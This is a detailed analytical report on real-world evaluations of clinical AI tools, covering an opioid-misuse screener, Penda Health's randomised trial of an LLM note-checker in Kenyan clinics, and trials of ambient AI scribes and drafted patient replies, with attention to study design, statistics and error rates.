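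A change in the patients seems at least as likely an explanation. Those who had consultations in 2023 were less likely to have a recorded alcohol problem (22.5%, down from 32.0%) or liver disease (5.2%, down from 10.7%). They were also less likely to receive medication for opioid use disorder (47%, down from 57%). If the specialists were seeing milder cases, we would expect fewer readmissions. The analysis adjusted for age, sex, race, insurance and an overall illness score, but these can't capture everything that affects readmission, such as whether a patient has somewhere to live.

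A before-and-after study cannot rule out other causes, because the alert is never the only thing that changes from year to year. The preprint says that no major systemic change could explain the improvement. But in December 2022, Congress abolished the special registration American doctors had needed to prescribe buprenorphine, one of the main treatments for opioid addiction. That may have made it easier for patients to continue treatment after they left hospital in 2023. The drug supply and the pressures of the pandemic also changed over these years. The team compared the same months of each year, which accounts for seasonal differences but not for these other changes.

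Random assignment would have dealt with these problems much better. The hospital could have shown alerts for a random half of flagged patients and hidden them for the rest, so that a change in the law or the drug supply would affect both groups alike. But one hospital would have struggled to find enough patients. A trial would need about 890 flagged hospitalisations to detect a fall in readmissions from 13.7% to 7.9%, and at Wisconsin's rate that would take nearly four years. The trial would actually need more than 890, because most flagged patients did not get a consultation through the alert.

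Joyce and colleagues discuss a compromise called a stepped-wedge trial, in which wards start using a tool at different, randomly chosen times. It is easier to run than a conventional trial but can need more patients and has its own biases. A simpler improvement is to plot the outcome month by month, which can show whether it was already changing before the tool was introduced.

Readmissions across the whole hospital did not change (odds ratio 1.00, 95% confidence interval 0.94 to 1.07). This is weak evidence against the alert, since a benefit for a few dozen patients would not show up among thousands. However, one part of the protocol in the supplement to the *Nature Medicine* article *Clinical implementation of AI-based screening for risk for opioid use disorder* (2025) lists readmission among all hospitalisations as the secondary outcome, while another part limits it to patients who had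 a consultation.

### The cost of an avoided readmission

The hospital spent $355,700 setting up the system and $106,100 running it for eight months. Almost all of the running cost was a machine-learning engineer's salary. Dividing the $106,100 by 15.6 avoided readmissions gives the study's figure of $6,801 each, with a 95% confidence interval from $3,915 to $50,524. An average readmission costs about $16,300, so on the central estimate the alert would save more than it costs to run.

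That calculation leaves out the set-up costs. Including them raises the figure for the first eight months to about $29,600, although it would fall if the hospital kept using the system for years. More seriously, the calculation assumes that the alert prevented all 15.6 readmissions. If it prevented only the five that might have occurred among the 34 patients referred because of it, the running costs alone were more than $20,000 per readmission prevented.

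UW School of Medicine and Public Health reports savings of $108,800. This appears to be a mistake, because $108,800 is what it would cost to avoid 16 readmissions at about $6,800 each. Under the study's assumptions, the hospital or its patients' insurers would have saved about $254,000 on readmissions, or $148,000 after running costs.

### Why this project reached patients

Majid Afshar could push the project through at every stage because he led the research, sponsored the software's deployment at the hospital, and worked there as a clinical informaticist, a doctor who specialises in health data systems. Researchers elsewhere often have to persuade a hospital to take an interest in their model. But the people evaluating the alert were also responsible for making it work, so an independent evaluation would be more convincing.

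The National Institutes of Health funded the research, including the work of health economists and specialists in putting new methods into practice. The hospital treated the screener as quality improvement, so the researchers did not need each patient's consent, which would have been impractical to obtain for a tool that reads every adult inpatient's notes.

A doctor who agreed with the alert could use the same screen to order a visit from the hospital's addiction consultation service. The service had run since 1991 and had four physicians and three counsellors by the time of the study. Doctors using NYUTron got a probability of readmission but had to work out for themselves what to do about it. A hospital that installed the Wisconsin software without having addiction specialists could face the same problem.

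### What could go wrong for patients

Any clinician who opens the chart sees an alert that the patient is at high risk of opioid misuse. If the alert is wrong, a doctor might give too little pain relief after an operation or treat an honest patient with suspicion. Someone could also copy the suspicion into a note, and later doctors would read it as fact. The man with abdominal pain may have stopped using heroin years earlier, and nothing in his triage note indicated otherwise.

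The study did not measure these harms. The protocol's risk section lists possible stress for clinicians using the tool, but it does not cover what a false label could do to a patient. Elsewhere, the protocol treats incorrect identification as an adverse event and has staff check the screening results against patients' charts every day. The hospital therefore probably has the records to count the false alerts, but the preprint does not give that count. It reports only that clinicians dismissed 102 alerts as inappropriate, and several of those could have been for the same patient.

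Dataset shift could also make the model less accurate, since it was trained on one Chicago hospital's notes from 2017 to 2019. Some notes now come from ambient scribes, which may record a patient's drug history in more detail or in different words. Afshar and colleagues planned quarterly reviews to catch a decline in performance and check for unfairness between groups of patients. An eight-month study is too short to show how well those reviews work.

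### The second trial, at Rush

The developers also tested the model at Rush, where the existing screening was much harder to beat. Nurses and social workers there were already screening patients by hand, and the plan was for the model to replace that manual screening. The hospital in Madison had no formal screening for opioid misuse before the alert. If the model missed many patients at Rush, fewer would get consultations, whereas doctors in Madison could make up for its mistakes.

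Rush could not afford to build the model fully into its record software, so Joyce and colleagues planned a simpler system that would process the day's notes overnight and email the addiction team a list of flagged patients each morning. This would avoid repeated alerts to ward doctors, but a patient could wait almost a day to appear on the list. The researchers thought that would be soon enough because patients at Rush already waited 1.6 days on average for a consultation.

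The trial ran from September 2022 to September 2024, with a year of manual screening followed by a year with the model. The registry entry, as reproduced on the trial-listing site Syfrah (2019), lists an enrolment of 64,996. The researchers posted results to the registry in October 2025, and Rojas and colleagues released a preprint in November. The trial can show whether the model is a good substitute for manual screening, but only through a before-and-after comparison. It also took place in the hospital whose notes trained the model, so it cannot show how the model would perform in a hospital that had no part in developing it.

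*Implementation of an opioid use disorder (OUD) machine-learning phenotype in real-time* (Li, Iscoe and colleagues, 2026) describes another group's model, which runs live in three emergency departments of a single American health system. It uses information available by the time of triage to find patients who might join a clinical trial and start buprenorphine. A 2026 review, *Artificial intelligence for alcohol, opioid, and cannabis use disorders screening and management*, found that opioid use disorder has the strongest evidence for AI-assisted screening of the three, but that such tools had succeeded only in well-resourced institutions. Those results may not carry over to a community hospital with no data engineers and no addiction team.

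## The Penda Health trial: a language model in Kenyan clinics

The Wisconsin study compared 2023 with earlier years, so other changes that year could explain its results. Penda Health, which runs primary care clinics in and around Nairobi, avoided this problem by randomly choosing which clinicians would get AI Consult, an LLM tool. It checks a clinician's notes during the visit and warns of possible mistakes. In a trial with 9,691 patients, clinicians with the tool wrote better notes and treatment plans, but their patients did not clearly do better. The trial was too small to rule out a modest benefit.

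### How AI Consult checks a note

Most of Penda's patients see a clinical officer. Clinical officers train for three years, complete a supervised year, and then diagnose and prescribe independently. Vyonne Njeri, a clinical officer at Penda, works in a team that may see five or six patients an hour, often with no specialist to consult, according to Michigan Public's *This AI tool promises a 'second pair of eyes' to clinicians* (2026).

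The officer records the visit in separate fields for the main complaint, clinical notes, tests, diagnosis and medicines. Each time the officer leaves a field, the software sends the record so far, without the patient's name, to OpenAI's GPT-4o. The model also receives fixed instructions that describe Penda's clinics, summarise clinical guidelines and give examples of when to raise an alert. It returns a colour, a reason and a suggested action.

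| Colour | Meaning | What the officer sees |
|---|---|---|
| Green | No concern | A tick |
| Yellow | Moderate concern | A bell, which the officer can open or ignore |
| Red | Safety-critical problem | A pop-up that the officer must acknowledge before continuing |

After acknowledging a red alert, the officer can still carry on without changing anything.

Njeri described a visit by a four-month-old boy with a fever and a stuffy nose, which looked like a cold. A yellow alert suggested checking the boy's heart because his heart rate was high. Njeri listened, heard a murmur and referred him to a specialist, who confirmed a heart defect.

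Penda took several attempts to get the timing of the alerts right, because of problems that a test on stored notes would have missed. Officers had to press a button to use an earlier version, from 2024, and they did so in only about 60% of visits. Penda then considered running the model when a patient left for the laboratory or pharmacy, but by that point the officer had often explained the plan to the patient and found it awkward to take back. After the new version launched in early 2025, staff who watched officers at work found that alerts were arriving too late because the clinics were sending so many requests at once. Engineers then cut the average wait to under three seconds.

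### The first study: fewer errors in the notes

*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) describes a study that ran from 30 January to 18 April 2025. Penda gave the new version to a random half of the officers at each of 15 clinics. For the other officers, the model ran without showing its output. The paper gives a total of 39,849 visits, although its two groups add up to 39,579.

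A panel of 108 physicians, 29 of them from Kenya, rated the notes from 5,666 visits without knowing which officers had the tool. The table covers the main study period, from March onwards. The error rates are approximate and derived from the paper's relative reductions and numbers needed to treat.

| Type of error | Without AI Consult | With AI Consult | Relative reduction (95% confidence interval) |
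|---|---|---|---|
| History-taking | 28% | 19% | 31.8% (21.9% to 40.5%) |
| Choice of tests | 35% | 31% | 10.3% (1.0% to 18.8%) |
| Diagnosis | 35% | 29% | 16.0% (6.9% to 24.2%) |
| Treatment | 57% | 49% | 12.7% (6.8% to 18.3%) |

The physicians found a treatment error in about half of all visits, even with the tool. But when Penda phoned patients eight days later, only 3.8% of those whose officer had the tool said they were not feeling better, compared with 4.3% of the others. That difference could easily be due to chance, and only about 38% of patients responded. The low rates in both groups suggest that most primary care patients recover whether or not a reviewer would approve of their treatment.

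When two physicians rated the same visit, their agreement on whether it contained an error was only fair, with a kappa of 0.22 to 0.29 depending on the type of error. OpenAI also paid for the study, selected the physicians and had employees among its authors, so there was good reason to want an independent test.

The tool had much less effect in its first month, when the reduction in treatment errors was only 4.3% and could have been due to chance. Officers left red alerts unresolved almost as often as colleagues who never saw them. Penda responded by appointing a champion at each clinic, coaching officers individually and telling them how they compared with their peers. The share of visits ending with an unresolved red alert fell to about 20%, but stayed at about 40% in the comparison group. The reductions in the table therefore reflect both the tool and the coaching. The median visit was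 also longer with the tool, at 16.4 minutes compared with 13.0.

Staff reported one death in each group. In the comparison group, a young adult with chest pain and a fast heart rate died after the model had raised several red alerts that the officer could not see. In the AI group, an infant with low oxygen died. The model had recommended giving oxygen, but red alerts did not display reliably that early in the rollout, so it is unclear whether the officer saw the recommendation.

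### The trial: 103 clinicians and 9,691 patients

A trial that followed patients much more closely began four days after the first study ended. *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) reports that the trial randomly assigned 103 clinical officers at 16 Penda clinics, 52 to work with AI Consult and 51 without it. The officers enrolled patients from 22 April to 16 July 2025. The Gates Foundation funded the trial.

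This design is called cluster randomisation because it assigns groups of patients instead of individuals. Here each cluster was one officer's patients. Assigning individual patients would have meant switching the tool on and off between visits, and officers might have used what they learned from one patient's alerts when treating the next. But patients of the same officer tend to have similar results, so each extra patient in a cluster adds less information.

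The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, which included returning with unresolved symptoms, an unplanned move to emergency or higher-level care, and harms or errors such as a missed diagnosis, an inappropriate prescription or death. Researchers phoned patients on days 3 and 14. Two members of a panel of six Kenyan family physicians then judged each reported event without knowing which group the patient was in.

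| | With AI Consult | Without AI Consult |
|---|---|---|
| Patients analysed | 4,693 | 4,654 |
| Treatment failure | 102 (2.2%) | 94 (2.0%) |
| Hospitalisation or death | 14 (0.3%) | 17 (0.4%) |
| Median length of consultation | 11 minutes | 11 minutes |

After adjustment for differences between clinics and between officers, the odds of treatment failure were 23% lower with the tool (odds ratio 0.77, 95% confidence interval 0.55 to 1.08), but the data were also compatible with anything from a 45% reduction to an 8% increase. Michigan Public reported "a 23% decrease in treatment failures", although the group with the tool had slightly more failures.

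### Why the raw and adjusted results point in opposite directions

The two groups were about the same size overall, but they were spread very unevenly across the clinics.

| Clinic | Patients with AI Consult | Patients without |
|---|---|---|
| Zimmerman | 1,088 | 401 |
| Umoja 1 | 310 | 723 |
| Pipeline | 90 | 585 |
| Kawangware | 329 | 24 |

Zimmerman supplied 23% of the AI group but only 9% of the comparison group. The first study had split the officers within each clinic, but the trial paper mentions no such step. Large imbalances were likely because each clinic had only six or seven officers, and some were much busier than others.

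This matters if some clinics have more treatment failures than others, perhaps because their patients are sicker. An invented example with two clinics shows how the results can reverse.

| | Failures without AI | Failures with AI |
|---|---|---|
| Clinic A | 40 of 1,000 (4.0%) | 90 of 3,000 (3.0%) |
| Clinic B | 30 of 3,000 (1.0%) | 8 of 1,000 (0.8%) |
| Both clinics | 70 of 4,000 (1.75%) | 98 of 4,000 (2.45%) |

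Patients with AI do better at both clinics but worse overall, because most of them attend the clinic where failures are common. Statisticians call this Simpson's paradox. The adjusted odds ratio avoids it by comparing patients within the same clinic. It also keeps one busy officer with many failures from influencing the result too much.

The adjusted figure is therefore the better guide, but it is still uncertain because it rests on only 196 failures across 16 clinics and 103 officers, or about 12 per clinic. The paper does not give the failure rate at each clinic, so readers cannot check which clinics caused the reversal. Agweyu and colleagues report that the estimates favoured the tool at 14 of the 16 clinics. But their model pulls each clinic's estimate towards the overall average, so this is much weaker evidence than 14 separate results would be.

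### Better notes and better care

The family physicians also reviewed the notes from 2,000 visits. Officers with the tool had higher odds of a better rating for diagnosis (odds ratio 1.74), treatment plan (1.71) and completeness of the note (1.68). All three results were statistically significant. The University of Birmingham, which was involved in the trial, put this finding in the headline of its announcement, *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial*.

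These ratings are process measures, which describe what clinicians did or wrote. Treatment failure is mainly a patient outcome, although its definition also includes some errors in care. *A primer on evaluation methods for large language models in healthcare* (2026) explains that changes in process measures are easier to attribute to the model, while outcomes such as death matter more but have many other causes.

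Notes are a particularly risky process measure for AI Consult because the tool comments on the notes, and officers can copy its suggestions into them before reviewers grade them. A suggestion to record the patient's allergies, for instance, could improve the rating without changing the treatment.

The tool had no clear effect on more specific measures of care in the trial, including the correct use of antibiotics or malaria drugs and the diagnosis and treatment of high blood pressure, though some of these estimates were very imprecise. Spending on antibiotics was $0.15 lower per patient, more than the $0.04 that GPT-4o cost. But the researchers decided on that analysis after the trial, and the $0.04 does not include staff or software.

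*Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery?* (Abaluck, Pless and colleagues, 2026) tested directly whether better notes mean better decisions. Community health workers at two clinics in Kano, Nigeria, examined 660 patients and wrote a care plan for each, which they could revise after receiving feedback from an LLM. A physician at the clinic examined and treated the same patients, then compared the two versions of the plan without being told which was which. For safety, nobody used the workers' plans or the LLM's feedback to treat patients.

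The health workers changed their prescriptions for 54% of patients, and in 95% of visits they said the LLM helped them provide better care. But the physicians who had met the patients found an error in 64.2% of the original plans, and the rate was only 0.9 percentage points lower after the LLM's feedback, a difference that could be due to chance.

Academic doctors who saw only the written records of a selected group of 59 patients judged that the feedback reduced the share of plans with an error by 15.8 percentage points. For the same patients, the physicians at the clinic found a reduction of 3.6 points, which could again have been due to chance. Much of the disagreement concerned patients with uncontrolled high blood pressure. The academics may have known more about the long-term risks, or the clinic physicians may have had a better idea of what the patients would actually do.

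The Kenyan reviewers, like the academics in Kano, saw only records, so their ratings are good evidence that the notes improved but weaker evidence that the decisions did.

Patients' reports can also be misleading. In Penda's first study, 7.9% of patients who had received inappropriate medicines sought care elsewhere afterwards, compared with 12.3% of those who had received only appropriate ones. Some people with a viral infection are probably happier to leave with antibiotics. If a tool discourages unnecessary prescriptions, more patients could therefore return to a clinic with unresolved symptoms, which the trial would count as treatment failure.

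### What officers did with the red alerts

The panel also examined 1,000 red alerts from the trial. It judged the advice definitely or mostly safe and appropriate in 918 cases, and at least somewhat unsafe or inappropriate in 42. Officers followed the advice completely in 195 cases, partly in 573 and not at all in 232.

The panel considered the officer's response justified in 284 cases and unjustified in the other 716. Officers refused the advice in 232 cases, so at least 484 of the unjustified responses came from officers who had followed some or all of it. In most of the unjustified cases, officers probably made one recommended change but skipped another that the panel thought important. Some may have had good reasons that they didn't write down, such as a patient being unable to pay for a test.

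Persuading officers to follow more advice would also lead them to follow more bad advice. In *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system*, Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026) had physicians review 1,469 visits from 2024, when officers still had to press a button for advice. The physicians found a potentially harmful recommendation in 115 visits (7.8%). Officers had adopted it at least in part in 67 of these, although they made no changes in 62% of visits overall. The model made some of its mistakes by misreading shorthand, such as taking "FGC" to mean "female genital circumcision" instead of "fair general condition". Follow-up found no patients who had come to harm. Penda's own staff had earlier checked 100 cases from the same version and found no unsafe advice, though at the physicians' rate they would have found about eight cases.

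The same problem appears with other models. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026), 46 physicians answered medical questions before and after seeing an LLM's advice, and their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. When the advice came with a source that supported it, physicians who had been wrong were more likely to accept a correct answer (77%, up from 34%). But physicians who had been right were much less likely to resist an incorrect one (35%, down from 92%).

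No safety problem emerged in the Penda trial. The reviewers did not attribute any of the 33 serious adverse events (27 hospitalisations and six deaths) to the tool. With so few events, the trial could have missed a rare harm.

### How many patients a trial would need

Agweyu and colleagues planned the trial to detect a fall in treatment failure from 2% to 1%. The comparison group's rate was 2.0%, exactly as they had assumed, yet they attribute the trial's limited precision to failures being rarer than expected. The problem was their assumption that the tool would halve the rate.

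A fall from 2.0% to 1.5% would be a more realistic target. The standard formula for the number of patients in each group is:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

p₁ and p₂ are the two failure rates. The value 1.96 sets the usual 5% threshold for statistical significance, and 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting the difference if it is real (80% power). With p₁ = 0.020 and p₂ = 0.015, n is about 10,800.

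That figure assumes that every patient is independent, so it has to increase to allow for patients who share an officer. The multiplier is called the design effect:

design effect = 1 + (m − 1) × ICC

In this formula, m is the number of patients per officer. The intracluster correlation (ICC) measures how similar results are among one officer's patients, from 0 (no more alike than other patients' results) to 1 (identical). With 90 patients per officer and an assumed ICC of 0.01, the design effect is 1.89.

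| Difference to detect | Patients per group, if independent | Patients per group, with 90 per officer |
|---|---|---|
| Treatment failure, 2.0% to 1.0% | 2,300 | 4,400 |
| Treatment failure, 2.0% to 1.5% | 10,800 | 20,400 |
| Hospitalisation or death, 0.4% to 0.3% | 54,700 | 103,500 |

The trial analysed about 4,700 patients per group. That gave it roughly a 30% chance of detecting a fall from 2.0% to 1.5%, so it would probably have missed a real improvement of that size.

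Running the trial for longer at Penda would not have solved this. If the ICC is 0.01, 51 officers can never provide more information than 5,100 independent patients would (51 / 0.01), however many patients they see. A trial would need at least 108 officers per group, or 227 if each saw 90 patients. Even the lower number is about twice as many as Penda had, so other clinic networks would have to take part.

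Agweyu and colleagues cite an estimate that a trial measuring rare events would need more than 100,000 patients. This fits the last row of the table, where the comparison needs about 109,500 patients in total even without clustering. Bilal Mateen, a co-author of the trial, gave Michigan Public a figure of about 139,000. The researchers considered extending the trial but decided against it because of the cost and practical difficulties.

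A smaller trial might be possible if it counted only visits in which the model raised a red alert, with the alerts hidden in the comparison group. In Penda's first study, officers with the tool made 31.5% fewer diagnostic errors than those without it in visits with a red alert about the diagnosis, compared with 16.0% fewer overall. However, they gradually learned to avoid triggering red alerts, so the patients with alerts in the two groups would become less comparable over time.

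### Did the tool help patients?

The simplest reading is that the language model did not help patients. The raw failure rates were almost the same, prescribing hardly changed, and the Nigerian physicians saw little improvement from similar advice. But a benefit is still quite possible. Agweyu and colleagues estimate five fewer treatment failures per 1,000 patients, with a confidence interval from 13 fewer to one more.

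An effect of that size would be well worth having. Penda has about 400,000 visits a year, so five fewer failures per 1,000 would mean about 2,000 fewer a year, for around $16,000 in model fees. A hospital considering an expensive new drug might reasonably stop after a result like this, but Penda has less reason to stop because the model is so cheap.

Weak uptake could explain why any benefit was small. The trial added no incentives to use the tool, which had worked well in the first study only after Penda started coaching. Consultations took 11 minutes in both groups, so officers with the tool can't have spent much extra time on its advice. Some officers in the comparison group may also have used AI Consult in the first study, until four days before the trial began. Anything they learned from its alerts would have reduced the difference between the groups.

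It seems most likely that the model had a modest benefit, limited by how officers used its advice. The trial did not demonstrate that benefit, though, and it measured what happens under ordinary conditions, which is what most clinics would get. Researchers would have to include coaching in a new trial to find out whether it makes the difference.

They could also use a better model. Penda chose GPT-4o partly because it answered quickly, and OpenAI's current GPT-6 models are several generations newer. More accurate red alerts would add little, because the panel already approved of 92% of the advice. Catching the errors that GPT-4o missed would help more. In the first study, physicians found treatment errors in 34% of the visits where the model's final rating of the treatment was green. A newer model should catch more of these, but an officer would still have to act on the alert.

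### Other randomised trials

Some of the 19 randomised trials with real patient data that Chen and colleagues counted tested uses of LLMs other than advice to clinicians. Several well-known trials of such advice did not involve patients who were waiting for treatment. In *GPT-4 assistance for improvement of physician performance on patient care tasks*, 92 physicians worked through five written cases with either GPT-4 or their usual resources. In *First, do NOHARM* (2025), a crossover study, 101 physicians each worked both with and without AI assistance.

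*A large language model for complex cardiology care* (O'Sullivan, Palepu and colleagues, 2026) tested AMIE, a medical system from Google, on the records of 107 real patients with suspected inherited heart disease. Nine general cardiologists assessed the patients' records with or without AMIE. Heart specialists who did not know which assessments had used AMIE found clinically significant errors in 13.1% of assessments made with it and 24.3% of those made without it. This is a larger improvement than Penda's first study found, perhaps because there is more for a general cardiologist to miss in rare heart diseases. But the patients had already received their care, so the trial could not show whether using AMIE would have helped them.

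Trials with sicker patients could measure outcomes more easily because serious events are more common. MetroWest Artificial Intelligence Research Workgroup's *Prospective Evaluation of a Point-of-Care Artificial Intelligence Model in Critical Care Outcomes* describes a planned trial of LLM advice for 1,000 intensive care patients in the United States. The trial's main measure, medical errors, is again a process measure. Even in intensive care, detecting a fall in the death rate from 20% to 15% would take about 900 patients in each group.

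## AI scribes and drafted replies: adopted before they were trialled

Ambient scribes and drafted replies to patients' messages have spread much faster than the models described in earlier sections. By June 2025, more than 1,700 American hospitals belonged to health systems that had adopted an ambient scribe or were installing one. The first results from a randomised trial came out five months later. The trials suggest scribes save clinicians a modest amount of writing and leave them less exhausted, but did not measure whether patients were better or worse off.

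### From a conversation to a draft

A clinician usually starts the scribe on a phone, with the patient's permission. Speech recognition software transcribes the conversation, and a language model drafts a note from the transcript under the usual headings. The clinician edits the draft and signs it. The urgent care journal JUCM describes one product in which clinicians can highlight part of the draft to see the matching transcript or hear the recording.

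The language model has to select what belongs in the note from a ten-minute conversation that may include small talk, a question the doctor asks twice and a dose the patient corrects halfway through. It misses whatever nobody says aloud. Maxim Topaz, who researches these tools, told The Hospitalist that scribes underrepresent examination findings the clinician notices but does not mention.

Drafted replies are simpler. Patients can write to their clinic through a portal, which is a website or app linked to the EHR. When a message arrives, the software passes it to an LLM, which drafts a reply. The clinician can edit and send the draft, or ignore it and write a new reply.

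### Adoption and evidence since 2023

The best national figure comes from Epic's list of customers. *Ambient AI Tool Adoption in US Hospitals and Associated Factors* (2026), from Emory University, reports that 1,744 of the 2,784 hospitals using Epic (62.6%) had adopted a scribe by June 2025. Those 1,744 make up 27% of all American hospitals, not counting adopters that use other record software. But the researchers counted every hospital in a health system as an adopter even if the system was still installing the tool or had given it to only some of its sites.

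Individual doctors use scribes less than these figures might suggest. In an American Medical Association survey of nearly 1,700 physicians, about 28% used AI to document billing codes, charts or visit notes, and 19% used it to draft replies to patients (O'Reilly, *More than 80% of physicians use AI professionally*, 2026). One health system gave a scribe to more than 2,400 clinicians on a single day, and ten weeks later they were using it for 20.1% of visit notes (Vanderbilt University, *Enterprise-wide simultaneous deployment of ambient scribe technology*, 2026).

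| Date | Adoption | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | Scribes and drafted replies move from pilots to full use | – |
| 2024 | – | Stanford study of drafted replies; six-system study of scribes, both without a comparison group |
| November 2024 | – | UCLA starts a randomised trial of two scribes |
| January 2025 | Vanderbilt's launch | UCLA trial ends |
| June 2025 | 62.6% of Epic hospitals | – |
| November 2025 | – | UCLA publishes its results |
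| Early 2026 | Epic makes its own AI charting broadly available | – |
| May 2026 | – | Duke publishes a randomised comparison of two scribes |

The 2023 date comes from the review *Artificial Intelligence and Clinician Burnout in the United States* (Sucharitrak, 2026), and the information about Epic's launch comes from PYMNTS's *Ambient AI Redefines Clinical Productivity at Scale*. According to UCLA's trial registration, as reproduced on Syfrah, UCLA already expected a rollout across its whole health system in spring 2025. The trial was meant to inform that rollout, so UCLA did more testing than most buyers. Still, UCLA Health's *UCLA study finds AI scribes may reduce documentation time* called the results the "first rigorous evidence" for a technology that thousands of facilities were already using.

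Hospitals had some reason to move quickly, because doctors wanted the tools and could tell within days whether they liked them. *The AI use case all health systems are adopting*, in Becker's Hospital Review, describes a survey of 43 health systems. All of them reported some adoption activity for ambient notes, and 53% rated their own success with AI for documentation as high.

### What the randomised trials found

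The UCLA trial, described in *Ambient AI Scribes in Clinical Practice* (2025), compared two scribes, Microsoft's DAX Copilot and Nabla, with usual care. Majid Afshar, who led the opioid screener project, ran a trial of a third product, Abridge, at the University of Wisconsin. The trial used a stepped-wedge design, with clinicians starting in three randomly assigned waves (Afshar and Baumann, 2026, *A Pragmatic Randomized Controlled Trial of Ambient Artificial Intelligence*). In *Comparing ambient scribes* (Chowdhury, Casey and colleagues, 2026), clinicians at Duke tried two unnamed products in random order.

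| | UCLA | Wisconsin | Duke |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clinicians | 238 | 66 | 160 |
| Comparison | Usual care | Clinicians waiting to start | The other scribe |
| Time spent on notes | Nabla 9.5% less; DAX 1.7% less (could be chance) | About 22 minutes less per day | Product B 3.2 minutes less per day than product A |
| Exhaustion or burnout | Lower with both, though Nabla's result was borderline | Lower | Lower with both than before the trial |

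The UCLA physicians used their scribe in only about a third of visits, which diluted its effect. If all of Nabla's saving came from the 29.5% of visits in which physicians used it, and all notes would otherwise have taken equally long, it cut the time for those notes by about a third. *Evaluating the impact of artificial intelligence scribes on clinical documentation*, a simulation study, found a much larger reduction in documentation time, 69.1%. Unlike physicians in a simulation, those in a clinic may have to catch up on the previous patient's note or skip the scribe because a patient would rather not be recorded.

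Wisconsin's time saving was still about 20 minutes a day (95% confidence interval 15 to 26) after the researchers removed a few extreme values created by their method of standardising the working day. The reduction in work outside normal hours was less robust. After a similar correction, it was about 11 minutes, with a confidence interval that reached zero. Duke's researchers found no meaningful difference between their two products in "pajama time", the work that doctors finish at home.

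The results for wellbeing look larger. In Wisconsin, the share of clinicians with high work exhaustion fell from 56.1% to 35.4%. Consultant360's *Ambient AI Scribes Linked to Lower Work Exhaustion in Multistate Pragmatic Trial* reports that professional fulfilment, the trial's other main measure, did not improve significantly. At UCLA, physicians with either scribe scored almost three points better on the Mini-Z, a questionnaire about burnout and working conditions, scored from 10 to 50.

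Clinicians in all three trials knew which tool they had, which can influence how people answer a questionnaire about stress. Everyone in Duke's trial had a scribe, so it can show which product clinicians preferred, but any improvement from before the trial could have had other causes. In *Use of Ambient AI Scribes to Reduce Administrative Burden and Professional Burnout*, the study at six health systems, burnout fell from 51.9% to 38.8% after 30 days. That fall could also have had other causes, because the clinicians were volunteers and there was no comparison group.

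A much larger, non-randomised study, published in *JAMA* in 2026, compared more than 1,800 clinicians who adopted a scribe at five health systems with 6,770 who did not. Mass General Brigham's *AI Scribes Linked to Modest Reductions in Electronic Health Record Use* reports that adopters spent 16 minutes less a day on documentation (10%). Their total time in the record software fell by only 13 minutes, so they may have spent some of the saving on other tasks in the software. They saw half a patient more per week, worth $167 a month in revenue. Only 32% of adopters used the scribe for more than half of their visits, and this group saved about three times as much documentation time.

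Rebecca Mishuris, the study's senior author, doubts that such modest savings can fully explain the reported drop in burnout. Typing may bother doctors more because it distracts them from the patient than because it takes time. In interviews after the trial, ten Wisconsin clinicians generally described focusing more on the patient and feeling less mental strain. If that is the main benefit, measuring time saved will underestimate it. But *Cognitive Workload and Mental Burden in Health Care Professionals Interacting With AI*, a meta-analysis, found that the effect on burnout varies enough between studies that a new hospital might see none.

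Human scribes may save more time where a hospital can afford them. In Mass General Research Institute's *Ambient AI Scribes and Human Scribes Reduce Emergency Physician Documentation Burden* (2026), which covers more than 198,000 emergency visits, human scribes cut documentation time by 3.3 minutes per note and AI scribes by 1.6 minutes. Neither helped doctors see more patients per hour. But AI scribes are much cheaper. Since its trial, the Wisconsin health system has cut the number of clinicians using remote human scribes from 250 to 35, saving $4.4 million.

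### Drafted replies at Stanford

There is less evidence on drafted replies. The best-known study, by Garcia and colleagues at Stanford, is one of the four live LLM studies that Artsi and colleagues found. It enrolled 197 clinicians in primary care and in clinics for gut and liver disease, and analysed results for 162. GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 drafted replies to 75% of the messages, and clinicians used an average of 20% of the drafts.

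The time clinicians spent on their inboxes did not change significantly, though they reported a lower workload and less exhaustion. Editing a draft may feel easier than writing a reply from scratch, even if it takes just as long. The study had no comparison group, so some of the improvement may also come from enthusiasm for a new tool.

Opinions of the tool varied widely by job. The researchers asked clinicians whether they would recommend it, then subtracted the share who would not from the share who would. The score was +71 among primary care pharmacists and −60 among primary care nurses. Clinicians complained about the drafts' tone, length and relevance. A pharmacist answering routine questions about refills probably gets more usable drafts than a nurse deciding whether a patient needs to be seen today.

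In summarising the study, Artsi and colleagues do not report how often clinicians missed an error in a draft. The closest evidence comes from tests of other kinds of advice. Sucharitrak cites a randomised trial in which flawed LLM suggestions worsened physicians' diagnostic reasoning, even though the physicians had been trained to use AI critically. This fits the earlier finding that physicians who start with the right answer often switch to a wrong one when it comes with a source. A drafted reply may be riskier in one respect, because the clinician may not have formed an opinion before reading it.

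### Errors in generated notes

Scribes make several kinds of error. The examples below come from a pilot at the University of California, Davis, and an audit of three commercial products.

| Error | In the consultation | In the draft note |
|---|---|---|
| Invention | A patient with chest pain gives an inaudible answer about allergies | The patient is allergic to aspirin |
| Omission | The doctor says the symptoms suggest gastroenteritis | Advice for the patient, but no diagnosis |
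| Wrong attribution | The patient's spouse takes medicine for anxiety | The patient takes it |
| Wrong status | A heart tracing still has to be arranged | The clinic did the tracing today |

The few invented words in the aspirin example could matter because doctors often give aspirin for a suspected heart attack, and a false mention of an allergy could stop them.

*Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI* (Taylor, 2026) reports the Davis pilot, in which 31 physicians used a scribe in July and August 2024. They rated 356 of their own draft notes for errors, usually on the same day as the visit. They found omissions in 18.0% of the drafts, invented information in 11.5%, and real information that the scribe had wrongly included or attributed in 9.3%. In 19 drafts (5.3%), an error could have caused serious harm if nobody had corrected it. Two-thirds of the drafts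 had no problems.

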